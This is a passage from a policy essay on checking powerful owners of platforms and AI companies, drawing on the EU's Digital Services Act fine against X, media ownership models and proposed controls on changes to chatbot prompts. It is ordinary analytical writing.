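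Personal liability could apply to a sole owner, whom voting reforms cannot constrain. The Commission's definition could also raise the maximum fine by counting the turnover of the owner's other businesses. For example, a platform might have an annual turnover of €3 billion and an owner who controls other businesses with a turnover of €97 billion. The 6% limit for one breach would be €180 million if only the platform counts, and €6 billion if all the businesses do. X did not disclose the turnover of all the businesses Musk controls. The Commission did not need the figure, because its fines were below the limit for X's holding company alone.

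The actual fine was small for Musk, about 0.3% of what he agreed to pay for Twitter. Fabbri suggests that large platforms may worry less about paying such sums than about revealing how they work, which would make the orders that came with the fine more important than the fine itself.

X has agreed to improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop contractually banning them from collecting it automatically. The European Commission gave the company six months from July 2026 to make these changes, followed by an outside audit (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. Even if X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years for access it has been required to give since August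 2023. Like the American privacy order against Twitter, the plan gives nobody inside the company the power to stop a launch.

X's companies and Musk have challenged the decision in separate cases at the EU's General Court. In September 2026 the American government asked to join the cases on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects that the Commission ignored the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders are not normally liable for a company's actions, and drew in American companies that had nothing to do with X. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

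The corporate veil encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, and it would be unfair to fine an investor for a decision that managers made. This argument is weaker for an owner who announces product changes himself. If the court rejects the Commission's reasoning, regulators could still fine X's companies, but Musk would no longer be personally liable.

### Models from newspapers and broadcasting

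News organisations have dealt with powerful owners for much longer than AI companies have. When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it issued a single "founders share" to a separate company run by trustees. The share gives the trustees enough votes to block anyone from taking control against their wishes. When Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees accepted the Thomson family's company as the controlling shareholder, and the family company promised to support Reuters' principles of independence and freedom from bias. The share had put the trustees in a strong position to set conditions for a dominant owner. Twitter's directors had no such share and obtained no promise about content when they sold to Musk.

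*The Guardian* has gone further, with a trust that has owned the newspaper since 1936 and appoints its editor, so no proprietor can give instructions. This suits a business that can live on its income and an endowment. It would suit an AI company less well, because a trust that had to sell shares to pay for computing would gradually lose the ownership that protects the company. Anthropic's trust is closer to the Reuters model, since it has votes but no claim on profits.

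Broadcasting regulators can also judge the owner. In Britain, Ofcom must be satisfied that every broadcasting licence holder is "fit and proper", and it revoked the licence of the Russian state-funded channel RT in March 2022. A similar test for chatbots and social media would give a regulator power over a sole owner. But companies would then need the state's permission to operate, and revoking a platform's licence would cut off all its users because of one person's conduct.

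The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, takes a milder approach. It requires news outlets to disclose who owns them and to take steps to protect editors' freedom to make individual decisions within the outlet's established editorial line. The owner may still decide that a newspaper is conservative or socialist, but should not order changes to a particular story, such as one about a friend. An AI company could similarly publish the values its chatbot is meant to express, while its owner stayed out of decisions about particular answers. Musk's promise to "fix" one of Grok's answers by morning would break such a rule.

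Protecting "editors" at an AI company, as one might at a newspaper, would achieve little unless someone also tested the product regularly. A newspaper editor can read an article before publication and take responsibility for it, but no one reads each of a chatbot's millions of answers in advance. A slant in those answers may come from training data, and there may be no individual decision for an editor to refuse. Newspaper readers also all see the same front page and can compare it with a rival's, while users of a personalised feed have no shared page to compare.

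### Controls for AI products

The simplest control is to publish the system prompt, as xAI already does, but that does not reveal changes made through fine-tuning. A fuller rule would require a dated log of every change to the prompt, the training instructions and the ranking weights, with the names of the people who requested and approved each change. The company could show the confidential parts only to an auditor.

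The log would be most useful if two people also had to approve each change. Suppose an owner wants a chatbot to stop describing him as a source of misinformation. An engineer would draft the change, and a reviewer from outside the product team would ask the chatbot a fixed set of political questions before and after the change and compare its answers. Urgent safety fixes could take effect at once but would expire after a day unless the reviewer approved them. If the reviewer objected to a change, it could go ahead only if the owner overruled the objection in writing.

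The rule would not stop a controlling owner, who could replace the reviewer, but it would slow the owner down and leave evidence.

A committee with a veto would be a stronger check. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that such a body could review a model before release, commission outside tests and perhaps block or delay the launch. They think its value would depend on its members' expertise, its resources and whether its decisions are binding. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes.

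Past ethics boards have been fragile. Google closed one a week after announcing it, after protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. By resigning, they alerted the public that something was wrong, but they also effectively ended the board. A veto is safer in a document that the chief executive cannot change alone, such as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general on its safety committee.

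Any such committee also needs to hear about problems. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose manager threatens to fire them for speaking up. An ethics board could advise the engineer and take the matter to the directors, but only if employees know about the board and trust it.

California has turned part of this idea into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices for making sure staff follow it. Developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on serious safety risks, and update officers and directors on the reports every quarter. These employees can also go to the state's attorney general, and the law forbids retaliation against them. New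 York's RAISE Act also focuses on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

These state laws do little about public discourse. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would probably protect an employee who reported that a chatbot might help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not one who reported a secret order to favour the owner's politics. The law also does not specify who inside the company must be able to stop a release, so a developer could comply by publishing a framework that leaves every launch decision to its founder.

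A company could also give some decisions to members of the public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends democratic oversight of AI development as one way to spread control without releasing dangerous models for anyone to copy. Choosing some members of an oversight board by lot would stop the founder from filling every seat with friends. Ireland randomly selected the 99 citizens who considered its abortion law in 2016 and 2017, before a referendum changed the law.

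Small random panels can be badly unbalanced. If the population is evenly divided on a question, a panel of 15 has about a 30% chance of giving one side at least two-thirds of the seats. For a panel of 99, the chance is about 0.1%. A large panel could settle broad questions, such as whether a chatbot should give opinions on elections, while a smaller group of specialists applied the answer. The citizens on the large panel would need weeks to hear evidence, so they could not approve every change to the chatbot's prompt. The company's staff could influence them by choosing the experts and writing the questions, so someone else should do both.

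### Free speech and control by governments

Critics fear these rules will lead companies to suppress lawful speech. A staff report by the US House Judiciary Committee (July 2025) called the DSA a censorship tool. The committee had subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation by the time it published *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026). Part of the concern is that European demands will affect Americans, which could happen if a company finds it cheaper to apply one set of rules everywhere.

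The case against X is a poor example of this danger. The committee's Republicans called the decision a pretext for censorship, but Jackson and Szóka (2026) dispute that reading in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*. None of the three breaches concerned a failure to remove a post. More open advertising records and better access for researchers should help people find out when a platform or a government interferes with what they see.

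The DSA's duty to reduce risks to public debate is harder to defend. People disagree about what harms public debate, and a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may delete lawful posts to be safe. Regulators can limit this danger by judging the company's process, such as whether it tested a ranking change and offered users an alternative feed, and leaving decisions about lawful opinions to the company. The line between process and content will not always be clear, because a regulator that keeps rejecting safeguards can push a company towards removing posts.

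American law limits such proposals more tightly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A law that ordered X to balance left and right in its feed would therefore probably be struck down. Rules that require disclosure or protect whistleblowers have a better chance of surviving, though companies can challenge those too. Such rules would let an owner keep a political slant as long as users could find out about it.

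Handing control to a government could also replace one unaccountable decision-maker with another. In 2021 the Hungarian radio station Klubrádió, which was critical of the government, went off the air after the Media Council refused to renew its licence. The ruling party's parliamentary majority had chosen the council's members. A fitness test for the owners of AI companies would give similar officials power over the answers millions of people receive.

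The Commission also has weaknesses. It investigates platforms, decides whether they have broken the law and sets the fines. Fabbri notes that it treats the evidence it collects as confidential by default. MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) records that the public first saw the Commission's reasons for fining X when American politicians released them in January 2026, almost four months before the Commission published the decision. X can still challenge the decision in an independent court, whereas users have no comparable way to challenge Musk's decisions.

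Governments may also side with the owner. Musk worked for the Trump administration in 2025, and its Justice Department is now supporting his case in Luxembourg. In July 2026 the department also asked to intervene in a civil rights lawsuit over power generation at an xAI data centre, as Cook and Chan report. Protections that depend on one regulator are therefore vulnerable to officials who want to control a platform or please its owner. Independent researchers, auditors and courts make either kind of interference easier to expose, but usually months or years after a product has reached its users.
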